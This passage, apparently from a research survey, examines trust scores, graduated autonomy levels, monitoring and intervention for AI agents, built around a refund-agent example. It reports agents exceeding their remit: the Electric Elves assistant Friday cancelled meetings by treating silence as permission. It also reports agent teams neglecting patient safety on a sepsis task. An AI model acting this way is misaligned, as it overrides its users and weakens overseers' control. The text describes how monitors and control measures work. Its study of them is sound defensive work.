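A more robust solution puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In some rounds, established players cheat any newcomer they meet, and the newcomer has to put up with it. The newcomer's losses have to be large enough that nobody gains by cheating and then starting again as a newcomer.

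1. Cheating earns a player an extra 1 now.
2. The player is still around in the next round with probability 1 − α, and has to return as a newcomer.
3. In a round with dues, a newcomer who meets an established player loses 1 instead of earning 1, a difference of 2. A newcomer who meets another newcomer earns 1, while an established player would have collected dues and earned 2, a difference of 1. The average difference is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α.
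4. If a fraction *q* of rounds have dues, cheating stops paying once (1 − α)(2 − α)*q* is at least 1.

With a turnover (α) of 10% per round, dues are necessary in about 58% of rounds. Each payment of dues reduces the pair's combined earnings by 1, so average earnings fall by α/(2 − α), or 5.3%. Newcomers bear most of this loss. On average, they earn slightly less than zero in their first round instead of 1, and they later recover about half of the difference by collecting dues from others.

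Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better if the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes. A good name is worth keeping only if established players earn sufficiently more than newcomers, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer earnings from newcomers to established players. In this model, a trial on low-stakes tasks is less efficient because newcomers lose earnings that no one else gains.

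That argument against trials does not fully apply to software agents, because in the model reputation is a reason to behave well, not a sign of skill. Dues may discourage a supplier from renaming a bad agent, but unlike a trial, they don't show whether a new agent can read an order correctly. The shop could combine the two by having the supplier provide the agent at a discount during the trial.

An entry fee can replace dues, but it's hard to set when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, turnover is 10% and wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. To stop wealthy players from cheating and then buying a new name, the fee would have to be at least 111. A poor player can expect to earn at most 10 from cooperating over a lifetime, so the fee would keep poor players out.

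Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once per community. The issuer checks the person's real identity but signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A person can still use an uncertified name, but others will distrust it. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the responsible person or company, because an owner can copy an agent freely. That would stop a supplier from escaping a bad record by renaming its agent, unless it could borrow someone else's identity.

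### Agents that change under the same name

An agent can also keep a good reputation after the agent itself has changed. Its supplier may replace the language model, edit the prompt or add a tool, and the agent may change its own memory as it works. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a permission out of date, shown here with examples from the shop.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
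|---|---|---|
| Control state | The supplier replaces the model or edits the prompt | Test the agent again |
| Capability | The agent gets a tool for changing prices | Work out again what it may do |
| Delegation | The agent hires a fraud checker | Give the fraud checker only the authority its part of the task requires |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Require a check before the new phase |
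| Trust context | Text from a customer's email becomes a lasting rule in the agent's memory | Track where the text came from |
| Enforcement | Someone weakens the approval rule | Block actions until an outside authority approves the change |

A change of phase is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it may keep the same model, memory and tools, but its next mistake could affect the public.

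In Zhang and Zhang's design, each permission includes a ceiling and a list of changes the agent can undergo without losing the permission. If the agent changes in any other way, a separate monitoring program suspends the permission before the next protected action, even if that action would stay below the ceiling. The monitor can always reduce the agent's authority, but it can increase it only when specified evidence supports the increase, and never above the ceiling. A new ceiling requires a new decision by the user.

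Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can then produce an effect outside the limits the user set. The proof assumes that the monitor sees every protected action, correctly limits what each action can do, and is beyond the agent's control. Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't show that the changed agent does its job well, and they did not measure how often their system would suspend agents needlessly. For example, a rule that suspended the refund agent after any change would stop it each time it saved a note about a customer.

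*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that still applies. If version 17 of an agent passed a test, that remains true after the supplier installs version 18, but the result may not apply to the new version. Shajari's program tracks the conditions each piece of evidence depends on. When a condition changes, the program identifies which claims about the agent still have support, and a policy turns those claims into permissions. After an update, an operator can suspend all risky permissions, keep only those whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the earlier tests covered such an update.

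Shajari tested the program on a simulated trading agent.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different model | The agent's authority shrank |
| Market conditions outside those the agent was tested in | The maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades |
| A return to normal market conditions | The agent regained its authority |
| A new colour theme on the dashboard | Nothing changed |

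The program also rejected an order that reached the gateway after a cut in authority, even though it had authorised the order before the cut. The shop would need the same protection if it approved a refund on Friday and the supplier replaced the agent's model before the payment went out on Monday.

These tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy set a $5,000 limit and let the agent keep trading live. The tests also didn't include an agent that learns while it works.

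### Measuring whether an agent has changed

An update may barely affect an agent's behaviour, so suspending the agent after every update can be wasteful. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) recommends comparing how much the new agent differs from the old one with how much the same agent varies between runs. Suppose the old refund agent judges the same 200 claims twice and gives different answers on 6 of them. If the new agent differs from the old one on 8, there is little sign of a change. If it differs on 30, the shop should find out which agent is right.

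The comparison should cover what the agents do, because an agent may promise to follow a policy and then break it under pressure. It should also include the agent's stored memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old memory and finding the stage (writing, retrieval or reading) at which any information was lost.

Undoing a change may not restore the old agent. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's instructions from being careful to being decisive, and let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Restoring the original instructions did not restore the original behaviour while those memories remained. The experiment used one small model, with another model as judge, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other agents. A shop that reverses a bad update should still check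 the agent before restoring its old score.

After a substantial update, the shop can treat the old agent's record as a borrowed score. Suppose the old agent got 950 of 1,000 refunds right, and the shop counts that record as only 20 refunds, 19 right and 1 wrong. The updated agent then starts with a score of 0.91. If its true accuracy is 50%, its score will fall below 0.7 after about 24 refunds, far sooner than with the full record. Unlike a forgetting factor, this method gives old evidence less weight only when there is a known reason to.

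### From one task to another

A record can also stop applying when the task changes. Large refunds may involve more complicated orders than small ones and attract more determined fraudsters, so an agent that is good at $20 refunds may be poor at $400 ones.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a system that keeps a separate trust score for each agent in each field of work. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 the first time it works in medicine, and the system never falls back on an overall average. This prevents an agent from using its reputation in one field to overrule a specialist in another. It also limits how much influence a false identity can build up.

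Another option is to give an agent a set of credentials, each covering one kind of task. A credential for refunds up to $50 could state how many the agent has handled, how many were wrong, which version handled them and who checked them. Another shop could then decide which credentials apply to its own work.

The finer the categories, the less evidence there is in each. With 95% confidence, a clean record of 1,000 refunds rules out an error rate above 0.3%. If the shop divides those refunds equally among 20 categories, the 50 in each rule out only a rate above 5.8%.

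The shop can compromise by treating the agent's record on one task as weak evidence about a similar one. Suppose the agent got 950 of 1,000 small refunds right but only 14 of its first 20 large ones.

| How the shop uses the small refunds | Score for large refunds |
|---|---|
| Counts them all equally | 0.94 |
| Counts them as 10 large refunds | 0.77 |
| Ignores them | 0.68 |

Counting every task equally hides the agent's trouble with large refunds. The right weight depends on how similar the two kinds of task are, which the shop can learn only by comparing how agents perform on both. The tasks may also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty. The task properties that Tomašev and colleagues list include how serious a failure would be, how much background the agent needs, and whether success is a matter of taste.

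### From working alone to working in a team

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team, even on the same task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how single agents and teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, handled the same programming tasks. It tested five Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. This was impossible, because catching enough cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The other task, recommending news articles that would attract many views without spreading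 misinformation, involved a similar conflict.

| Model | Drop in sepsis cases caught by teams, in percentage points | Drop in news safety score for teams, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

The shop couldn't correct for this by taking a fixed amount off every agent's score when the agent joins a team, because the drops vary by task. Mythos Preview had by far the largest drop on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

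Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients and to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. A language model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

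Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. A team's reliability therefore depends on how its members divide responsibility, as well as on the model they use.

A shop that scores each agent only on its own part of the work would miss failures of the team as a whole. The photograph reader, the fraud checker and the refund agent could each do their own job correctly without noticing that a customer has claimed three times for the same broken vase. The shop needs a separate record for the team, based on the refunds the shop pays, and should check that record again whenever the team gets a new member or divides the work differently.

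## Deciding when to delegate and when to take control back

A trust score of 0.95 may be high enough to let an agent issue a $10 refund but too low for a $500 one, so the shop needs a rule that weighs the score against what could go wrong. It also needs a way to take over if the agent runs into problems partway through.

### Marsh's cooperation threshold

Marsh proposed an early rule of this kind. One agent relies on another if its trust in the other for the task at hand exceeds a cooperation threshold:

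threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Perceived risk and perceived competence are the trustor's estimates of the danger and of the other agent's ability at this task. Both are zero or more. General trust is based on earlier dealings and runs from −1, complete distrust, to just under 1. An optimistic agent uses the highest value it remembers from similar situations, a pessimistic one the lowest and a realistic one the average. Importance is how much the task matters to the trustor, from 0 to 1.

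The trustor compares this threshold with its situational trust, which is utility × importance × general trust. Utility, which ranges from −1 to 1, is what the trustor stands to gain. Suppose the shop sets general trust at 0.9, utility at 0.8, importance at 0.5, risk at 0.4 and competence at 0.7. Its situational trust of 0.36 exceeds the threshold of 0.125, so it delegates.

Marsh himself raised several objections to the formula. If competence is 0.5 and general trust is −0.5, the formula divides by zero. If distrust outweighs competence, the threshold becomes negative, which can produce absurd decisions. With a competence of 0.2, a general trust of −0.7 and the maximum risk of 1, the threshold in the example falls to −1. Situational trust is higher, at −0.28, so the shop would give a very risky task to an incompetent agent that it distrusts. Marsh considered removing trust from the formula,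 as in an earlier version that divided risk by competence alone.

A trustor may also demand more trust for an important task because it wants the task done well, or accept less because the task is urgent. Marsh mostly used a formula for the first case and offered another for the second. But the first formula multiplies both situational trust and the threshold by importance, so importance doesn't affect the decision. In the shop's example, raising importance from 0.5 to 1 doubles situational trust to 0.72 and the threshold to 0.25.

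The idea that required trust should depend on the situation has lasted better than the formula. The formula's inputs have no units, so the shop cannot check whether a risk of 0.4 is correct, as it could with an estimate in dollars.

### Comparing the cost of approval with the cost of an error

Suppose an employee's approval costs *c*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and employees catch every error. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, letting it act alone costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is less than *c* when

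*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If approval takes $2 of an employee's time and a wrong refund loses $50, the agent should act alone when its chance of success is above 0.96. For a $500 refund, the threshold is 0.996. Under the beta model, a new agent passes the first threshold after 24 correct refunds in a row and the second after 249.

Employees who miss errors make approval less valuable. If they catch only a fraction *k* of errors, the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/(*kL*).

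| Loss from a wrong refund | Threshold if employees catch every error | Correct refunds in a row needed | Threshold if employees catch 80% | Correct refunds in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.875 | 7 |
| $50 | 0.96 | 24 | 0.95 | 19 |
| $100 | 0.98 | 49 | 0.975 | 39 |
| $500 | 0.996 | 249 | 0.995 | 199 |

Careless reviewing therefore makes it easier for an agent to qualify to act alone, although the agent is no better. If employees caught only 4% of errors, having one check a $50 refund would never be worth the $2 it costs, however bad the agent was. The formula would then let the agent act alone, even though the shop might do better to improve its reviewing or stop using the agent.

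In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) credit Horvitz and colleagues with a more general version of this rule, in which an agent hands a decision to a person when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of deciding alone. Other researchers had used only part of this calculation. Some made the agent hand over decisions whenever it was very uncertain, which would interrupt an employee over a doubtful $3 refund. Others made it hand over a decision whenever an error could do serious harm, which would send every $500 refund to an employee even if the agent almost never made mistakes.

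Expected loss also gives a different answer from Shi and colleagues' rule, which divides trust by risk. Under that rule, agents with trust scores of 0.90 and 0.99 get results only 10% apart at the same risk, but their expected losses on a $500 refund are $50 and $5.

### Whether trust is more than a probability

All these calculations reduce trust to one number. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that this leaves out most of what trust is. In their theory, trust consists of the trustor's goal and its beliefs about another agent.

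| Belief | What the trustor believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | The agent is able to do the task |
| Disposition | The agent will actually do it |
| Dependence | The trustor needs the agent, or is better off relying on it |
| Fulfilment | The trustor will achieve its goal |
| Willingness | The agent has decided to do the task and intends to |
| Persistence | The agent will not change its mind or give up |
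| Self-confidence | The agent knows that it can do the task |

One model calculates a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of four beliefs: that circumstances allow the agent to succeed, that it has the ability, that it intends to do the task, and that it will persist. Ability, intention and persistence count as internal trust because they concern the agent itself, while circumstances are external.

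They mainly argue that the same total score can require different decisions. Suppose one refund agent judges 99% of orders correctly when the database is right, but the database is right only 80% of the time. Another agent judges only 80% of orders correctly when its database is right, which is 99% of the time. Both issue about 79% of refunds correctly. The shop should repair the database in the first case and replace the agent in the second, but it can't tell which to do from a score of 0.79.

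They also argue that a bare probability can't explain which evidence matters. A father worried about the young man accompanying his daughter will ask about the man's character and upbringing, but not the colour of his car. It takes a theory of how people behave to explain why.

Castelfranchi and Falcone report an opposing view from the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that calling a decision to accept a risk "trust" adds nothing to the analysis. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability. A probabilist can reply that Castelfranchi and Falcone's own formula is a product of probabilities. A model with separate probabilities for the database and the agent would predict the effect of repairing each one and show which evidence is relevant to which.

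Such a model could improve on the formula, which assumes that the beliefs are independent. If the database is right for 90% of orders and the agent judges 90% correctly, multiplying the two predicts that 81% of refunds will be correct. But if the agent misjudges exactly the orders with wrong records, 90% will be correct.

The probabilist convincingly defends probability, but not the use of a single trust score, because a shop that stores only the 0.79 loses the information it needs to choose a remedy.

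Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit on acceptable damage departs further from expected loss. A trustor may refuse to delegate because the possible damage is too great, however unlikely it is and however large the benefit. Under expected loss, any danger would be acceptable if its probability were low enough. The limit is sensible where the shop can't measure the probability, as with disasters too rare to show up in the agent's record.

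### Control while the agent works

In their work on adjustable autonomy, Falcone and Castelfranchi treat control as monitoring plus intervention. They describe four ways control can affect trust.

- Control can replace trust. The shop can use an agent it knows nothing about if an employee checks every refund.
- It can complete trust that is not quite sufficient. The shop might rely on the agent for ordinary orders but check those from abroad.
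- It can raise trust, because an agent may work more carefully when it knows that someone is watching.
- It can lower trust, because constant checking may make a worker resentful or unwilling to use initiative.

Resentment is a concern with people rather than refund software, but Castelfranchi and Falcone also list drawbacks of excessive control that apply to both. Checks take time and can interfere with the work, and detailed instructions can prevent the agent from using knowledge that the trustor lacks. They add that surveillance doesn't remove the need for trust. A shop that checks every refund must instead trust the employees and software that do the checking.

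Adjusting a delegation during a task takes timely feedback and the power to intervene. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent get half of its 200 daily refunds wrong, at $40 each. The shop can lose $4,000 before it notices if it checks the results once a day, or about $500 if it checks every hour of an eight-hour day. Hourly reports help little unless someone on duty reads them and is able to stop the payments. The shop could also hold each payment for a day, so that a daily check can prevent the loss.

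Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What the shop might do |
|---|---|
| Stop the task | Halt the refund |
| Take over some or all of it | Have an employee finish the claim |
| Correct the task | Tell the agent to arrange a replacement instead of a refund |
| Specify it more or less tightly | Require a photograph of the damage, or drop that requirement |
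| Repair the delegation | Leave the task as it is, but have an employee restore a missing order record |

When the agent is demoted to level 1, an employee takes over the final decision. That won't help if the order record is missing, because the employee can't see it either.

### When the person doesn't answer

The expected-loss formula assumes that an employee answers at once. The Electric Elves, an office system at the University of Southern California, showed what can happen when people don't. It gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday's hardest decision was whether to tell colleagues that the user would be on time for a meeting. The user usually knew best, but might be unable to reply while everyone else waited.

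In the first version, Friday learned from examples what its user would decide and when the user wanted to be asked. If the user did not reply, Friday waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The developers then had Friday act alone after five minutes without a reply. Scerri and colleagues report four failures of the resulting system:

- Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from a few examples.
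- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- It postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered a user for a presentation that the user did not want to give.

When Friday got no reply within the time limit, it had treated that as permission to act, even on decisions it made badly. It also didn't account for some errors being much more serious than others. For example, wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director is worse than postponing a meeting.

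Scerri and colleagues replaced this version with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no answer, ask again, and finally decide by itself. To compare strategies, it considers how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the user may reply, what waiting costs, and what a postponement costs and gains. For a strategy of asking until time *T* and then acting alone, the expected benefit is

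∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*ᵤ − *W*(*t*)]d*t* + *S*(*T*)[*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

*P*(*t*) describes how likely the user is to reply at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability of no reply by time *T*. *Q*ᵤ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the user's and the agent's decisions, which are assumed constant here, and *W*(*t*) is the value lost by waiting until *t*. The integral covers replies that arrive by *T*, and the other term covers the case in which the agent has to decide.

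An agent waiting for approval should stop waiting when another hour would cost more than it is expected to gain. Suppose the refund agent is 96% likely to be right about a $150 refund. Acting alone would lose $6 on average, while approval would avoid that loss for $2, a net gain of $4. If there is a 20% chance that an employee will answer within the next hour, waiting that hour is worth 80 cents. If the customer's impatience costs the shop 50 cents in the first hour, 70 cents in the second and $1 in the third, the agent should wait two hours and then decide alone. If the refund is above the agent's ceiling, it should keep the payment on hold instead.

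A trust score affects this calculation by changing the value of the agent's decision, but the score alone isn't enough to determine who should decide. The same agent should ask an employee who is at a desk, but act alone when everyone has gone home. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected benefit of four strategies for a small meeting in which the user was an active participant.

| Where the user is | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
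|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The enormous losses result from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, and it is unrealistic for a missed meeting to do 4 million times as much harm as a good decision does good. Still, asking and waiting a limited time for an answer beat deciding alone in all three cases. In simulations with random mixtures of decision-makers, which also assumed exponential growth, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control 70% of the time. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there.

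The improved system chose its actions with a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of steps whose results are uncertain. Ten people used it between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled. Friday, the software agent, usually made at least half of the delays without asking. The software picked the presenter in five of seven auctions held for that purpose, and a person picked in the other two.

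None of the four serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. Some users disliked having their location tracked and posted online, and some began to arrive early for meetings in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The results are encouraging, but they come from one research group that included the system's developers, with no similar group for comparison.

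In tests of its decision rules, Friday asked most often when the penalty for postponing a meeting was moderate. When the penalty was low, it could safely postpone without asking, and when the penalty was very high, it could confidently decide not to postpone. An agent that rarely asks may be handling easy decisions, so the shop can't judge its caution from the number of questions alone.

Users could also impose rules that Friday's calculations could not override. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in particular situations. Combining ten such rules from different users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations that Friday had to plan for and made planning 28% faster.

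### Changing permissions with Kaa

Friday chose who would make a decision and when. *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2005) describes Kaa, a program that can change the limits on the agent. Kaa works within KAoS, a system in which people write policies that permit, forbid or require particular actions. It compares the expected benefit of several changes, such as widening a permission, adding an obligation or giving the agent a new capability. If one is better than leaving things as they are, Kaa makes that change.

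Suppose the refund agent receives a $60 claim, just above its limit at level 2, when no employee is available. A system like Friday would choose whether to ask, wait or postpone. Kaa could raise the limit for this claim, or require the agent to obtain a second photograph before paying. Kaa is therefore closer than Friday to the graded permission systems of 2025 and 2026. A program that can widen permissions needs a limit on how far it can widen them, because a wrong estimate of the benefit could otherwise lead it to remove the limit meant to contain the damage.

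Bradshaw and colleagues say people's trust in an agent rests on three judgments: how competent it is, how benevolent it is, and how quickly and reliably people can correct its behavior when something goes wrong. The third depends as much on the shop's controls as on the agent. A mediocre agent whose payments the shop can cancel within a day may deserve more freedom than a better agent whose payments are final.

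### Choosing between trust, monitoring and incentives

Monitoring costs money, so a trustor also has to decide how much of it to buy. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented a model in 2011 that compares five options:

1. Rely on the agent's general trust score.
2. Offer payment that depends on the result, without watching the work.
3. Monitor how much effort the agent puts in, and pay accordingly.
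4. Offer payment that takes into account how the result will affect the agent's reputation and future earnings.
5. Do not delegate.

The trustor works out the best contract with each available agent under each option and chooses the contract with the highest expected benefit. If a shop uses a supplier's refund agent, effort could mean how thoroughly the agent checks each claim. The supplier might save money by running a cheaper model, and the shop might not notice from a handful of results. Payments and reputation would influence the supplier, who chooses the model, rather than the software itself.

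The researchers simulated 40 trustors and 500 agents in small groups that changed every five rounds. Agents also left at random, and new ones replaced them.

| Options available, besides not delegating | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| General trust score only | 1.8 |
| Payment by result, without monitoring | About 0 |
| Payment by result, with or without monitoring | About 2.4 |
| The same, plus reputational incentives | About 3.6 |

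Payment by result did worse than the simple score because it required the trustor to know how well each agent performed at each level of effort, which the trustor could not learn without monitoring. Trustors that could monitor did so often at first and less as they learned, but they never stopped completely because unfamiliar agents kept arriving.

The test included no large losses. A trustor gained 12 from a success and lost 1 from a failure, so even after paying an agent 3 for high effort, it would gain on average if the chance of success was above 31%. The shop needs a 99.6% chance of success for a $500 refund, so the same mix of trust and monitoring may not suit it.

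Burnett and colleagues value monitoring by calculating how much one more observation could change the expected benefit of the next interaction. Under the beta model, a success raises a new agent's score from 0.50 to 0.67. If a success is worth 12, this raises the expected benefit by about 2, which is also the cost of monitoring in the simulation. For an agent with eight successes and no failures, another success raises the score only from 0.90 to 0.91 and the expected benefit by about 0.1.

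This method has two weaknesses. It uses the larger of the two possible benefits, after a success or after a failure, and ignores how likely each outcome is, so it assigns some value to monitoring even when neither result would change what the trustor does. It also considers only the next interaction, although the same evidence may improve hundreds of later decisions.

The second weakness matters for the refund agent. After 23 correct $50 refunds in a row, its score is 0.96, so reviewing a refund and letting the agent act alone both cost $2 on average. Suppose the shop reviews one more refund before deciding how to handle the next 1,000. There is a 96% chance that this refund is correct, in which case the score rises to 0.962 and letting the agent act alone costs $1.92 per refund on average. If the refund is wrong, the score falls to 0.923 and the shop keeps reviewing refunds at $2 each. The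 extra review saves about $74 on average over the next 1,000 refunds, and the losses it may prevent offset its own $2 cost on average.

If promotion would end the checking, the shop should therefore keep reviewing for a while after the score passes 1 − *c*/*L*. How long depends on how certain the score is. If the shop keeps checking a random sample after promotion, it can promote the agent sooner, because it could still discover that the promotion was a mistake.

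## Rules that turn a trust score into permissions

The shop can use the expected-loss threshold to decide when the agent should issue a single refund on its own. To build autonomy levels from such thresholds, the shop must also choose the number of levels, how much evidence a promotion requires, how quickly a failure leads to demotion, and which actions always need approval.

### How many levels, and how far apart

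With few levels, each promotion is a large step. Moving from level 2 to level 3 lets the agent issue refunds of up to $500 without approval, instead of $50, and it needs 249 correct refunds in a row to justify that promotion. An extra level at $150 would require only 74, so employees could stop reviewing refunds between $50 and $150 sooner. But each extra level adds a threshold that the agent can cross by chance, and employees have to remember what every level allows.

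The levels also have to mean something to the people responsible for the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, with informal names from "hands on" to "mind off". At the middle level, "eyes on", a person approves each action unless the agent can undo it or limit the damage. A trust score doesn't determine how much responsibility the shop should accept, so the shop has to define the levels before it computes any scores.

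An agent can also have a different level for each skill. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) records trust separately for each skill, in data fields that no language-model agent may change. The refund agent could then be at level 3 for refunds and level 0 for price changes.

In August 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, published *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, which proposes four tiers of autonomy for agents. An agent's tier depends on a score from 0 to 100 that covers its latest 50 actions.

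| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 to 40 | Read and list information |
| T2 | 41 to 70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with a review of anomalies |
| T4 | 91 to 100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, it needs a score at least 5 points above the bottom of that tier throughout a window of 50 actions. It then stays in the tier until its score falls below the bottom. For example, an agent needs 76 to enter T3 but only 71 to stay there. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. TRAP, the policy in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, also has asymmetric thresholds, so an agent's authority depends on its history as well as its current condition.

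The gap makes an agent less likely to move back and forth between tiers, though AWS says it prevents this. If the score were the percentage of correct actions, an agent that is right 93% of the time would score 96 or more in 31% of 50-action windows and 90 or less in 27%. It would still change tiers occasionally without getting better or worse.

Because safety counts for only 20% of the AWS score, AWS also sets a separate minimum for safety and demotes an agent that falls below it, whatever its total score. Operators' rejections also cap the safety score, so an agent that has 30% of its proposals rejected can't score above 70 for safety.

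The evidence is weak at both the lowest and highest tiers. An agent at T1 can only read and list, so its record there is weak evidence of how well it writes. The shop's level 0 is more informative because the agent drafts refunds and an employee corrects them. An agent could qualify for T4 after about 100 actions, since it needs 50 high scores in a row and each score covers the latest 50 actions. Even 100 flawless actions rule out only failure rates above 3%, which is little support for full access.

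### How much evidence a promotion needs

*SAFEFLOW* gives each agent and each piece of information a trust level, numbered from 0, the most trusted. An agent can't see information with a lower number than its own. An agent can move one level closer to 0 if its beta score over its latest 100 operations is above 0.98.

The score starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the plain beta model. After 100 operations without a violation, it is 101/102, or 0.990. With one violation among the 100, it is 100/102, or 0.9804, which just passes. With two, it is 99/102, or 0.971, which fails.

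For larger promotions, *SAFEFLOW* examines a longer record, such as 150 or 200 operations. The table shows how likely agents with different true violation rates are to pass, assuming violations are independent.

| Operations examined | Violations tolerated | Agent with 1% violations passes | Agent with 2% violations passes | Agent with 5% violations passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 40% | 3.7% |
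| 150 | 2 | 81% | 42% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 3 | 86% | 43% | 0.9% |

A longer record is better at excluding an agent that breaks the rules 5% of the time. It barely affects an agent that breaks them 2% of the time, whose chances of promotion rise slightly because the tolerated share of violations grows from 1% to 1.5%. To make larger promotions harder to earn, the designers would have to raise the threshold as well as lengthen the record. They could also apply the threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval, as *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* does for high-stakes decisions. An agent would then need 189 operations in a row without a violation to reach 0.98.

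These figures assume that every operation counts as 1. *SAFEFLOW* weights operations by *ce*^(−*k* × level), where *level* is the information's level, so handling sensitive information counts for more. It doesn't specify the positive constants *c* and *k*, which can greatly affect how strict the rule is. If every operation has a weight of 0.96 or less, the rule allows no violations in 100 operations. If every weight is 0.48 or less, even 100 operations without a violation aren't enough for a one-level promotion. With *c* and *k* both set to 1, operations on level 1 information have a weight of 0.37, so an agent that handled only such information could never earn that promotion from its latest 100 operations.

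A violation leads to immediate demotion. The agent's new level is one step less trusted than the information it mishandled, so it can no longer see that information. But the rule doesn't restart the count of operations, so an agent with 99 good operations and one violation still has a score of 0.9804, which qualifies it for promotion straight away. A verifier, a second language model with a more trusted level than the agent, makes the change and could refuse. Counting only operations after the latest demotion would be safer.

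The designers tested *SAFEFLOW* with ten models on 332 scenarios containing traps such as fake buttons and forged prices. The models acted unsafely in 56% to 79% of scenarios without it and in none with it. The system also labels information and checks each action against the user's task, so these results don't show how much the promotion rule contributed.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base promotion on how often people correct an agent's work. An agent has to meet these conditions separately for each skill:

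- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- Its correction rate is below a fixed limit.
- If an automatic quality scorer is available, enough of its outputs pass.
- A person authorises the promotion.

Under the requirement to improve, an agent that has never needed a correction can't be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady rate of 1% is promoted only if its latest window happens to look better than the earlier one. Promoting agents once there is enough evidence that their correction rate is below a fixed limit would avoid both problems.

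Weber and Taneja also point out that a low correction rate can mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend planting occasional test cases. If the shop slips 20 wrong refunds into the queue and the employee approves 8 of them, the employee is catching about 60% of mistakes. A correction rate of 2% would then suggest a true error rate of about 3.3%.

### How fast to demote and how slowly to forgive

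*AGENTCAP* lowers trust scores faster than it restores them. By default, three anomalies in a row isolate an agent that starts with a score of 0.8, and making up for one anomaly takes 79 normal outcomes.

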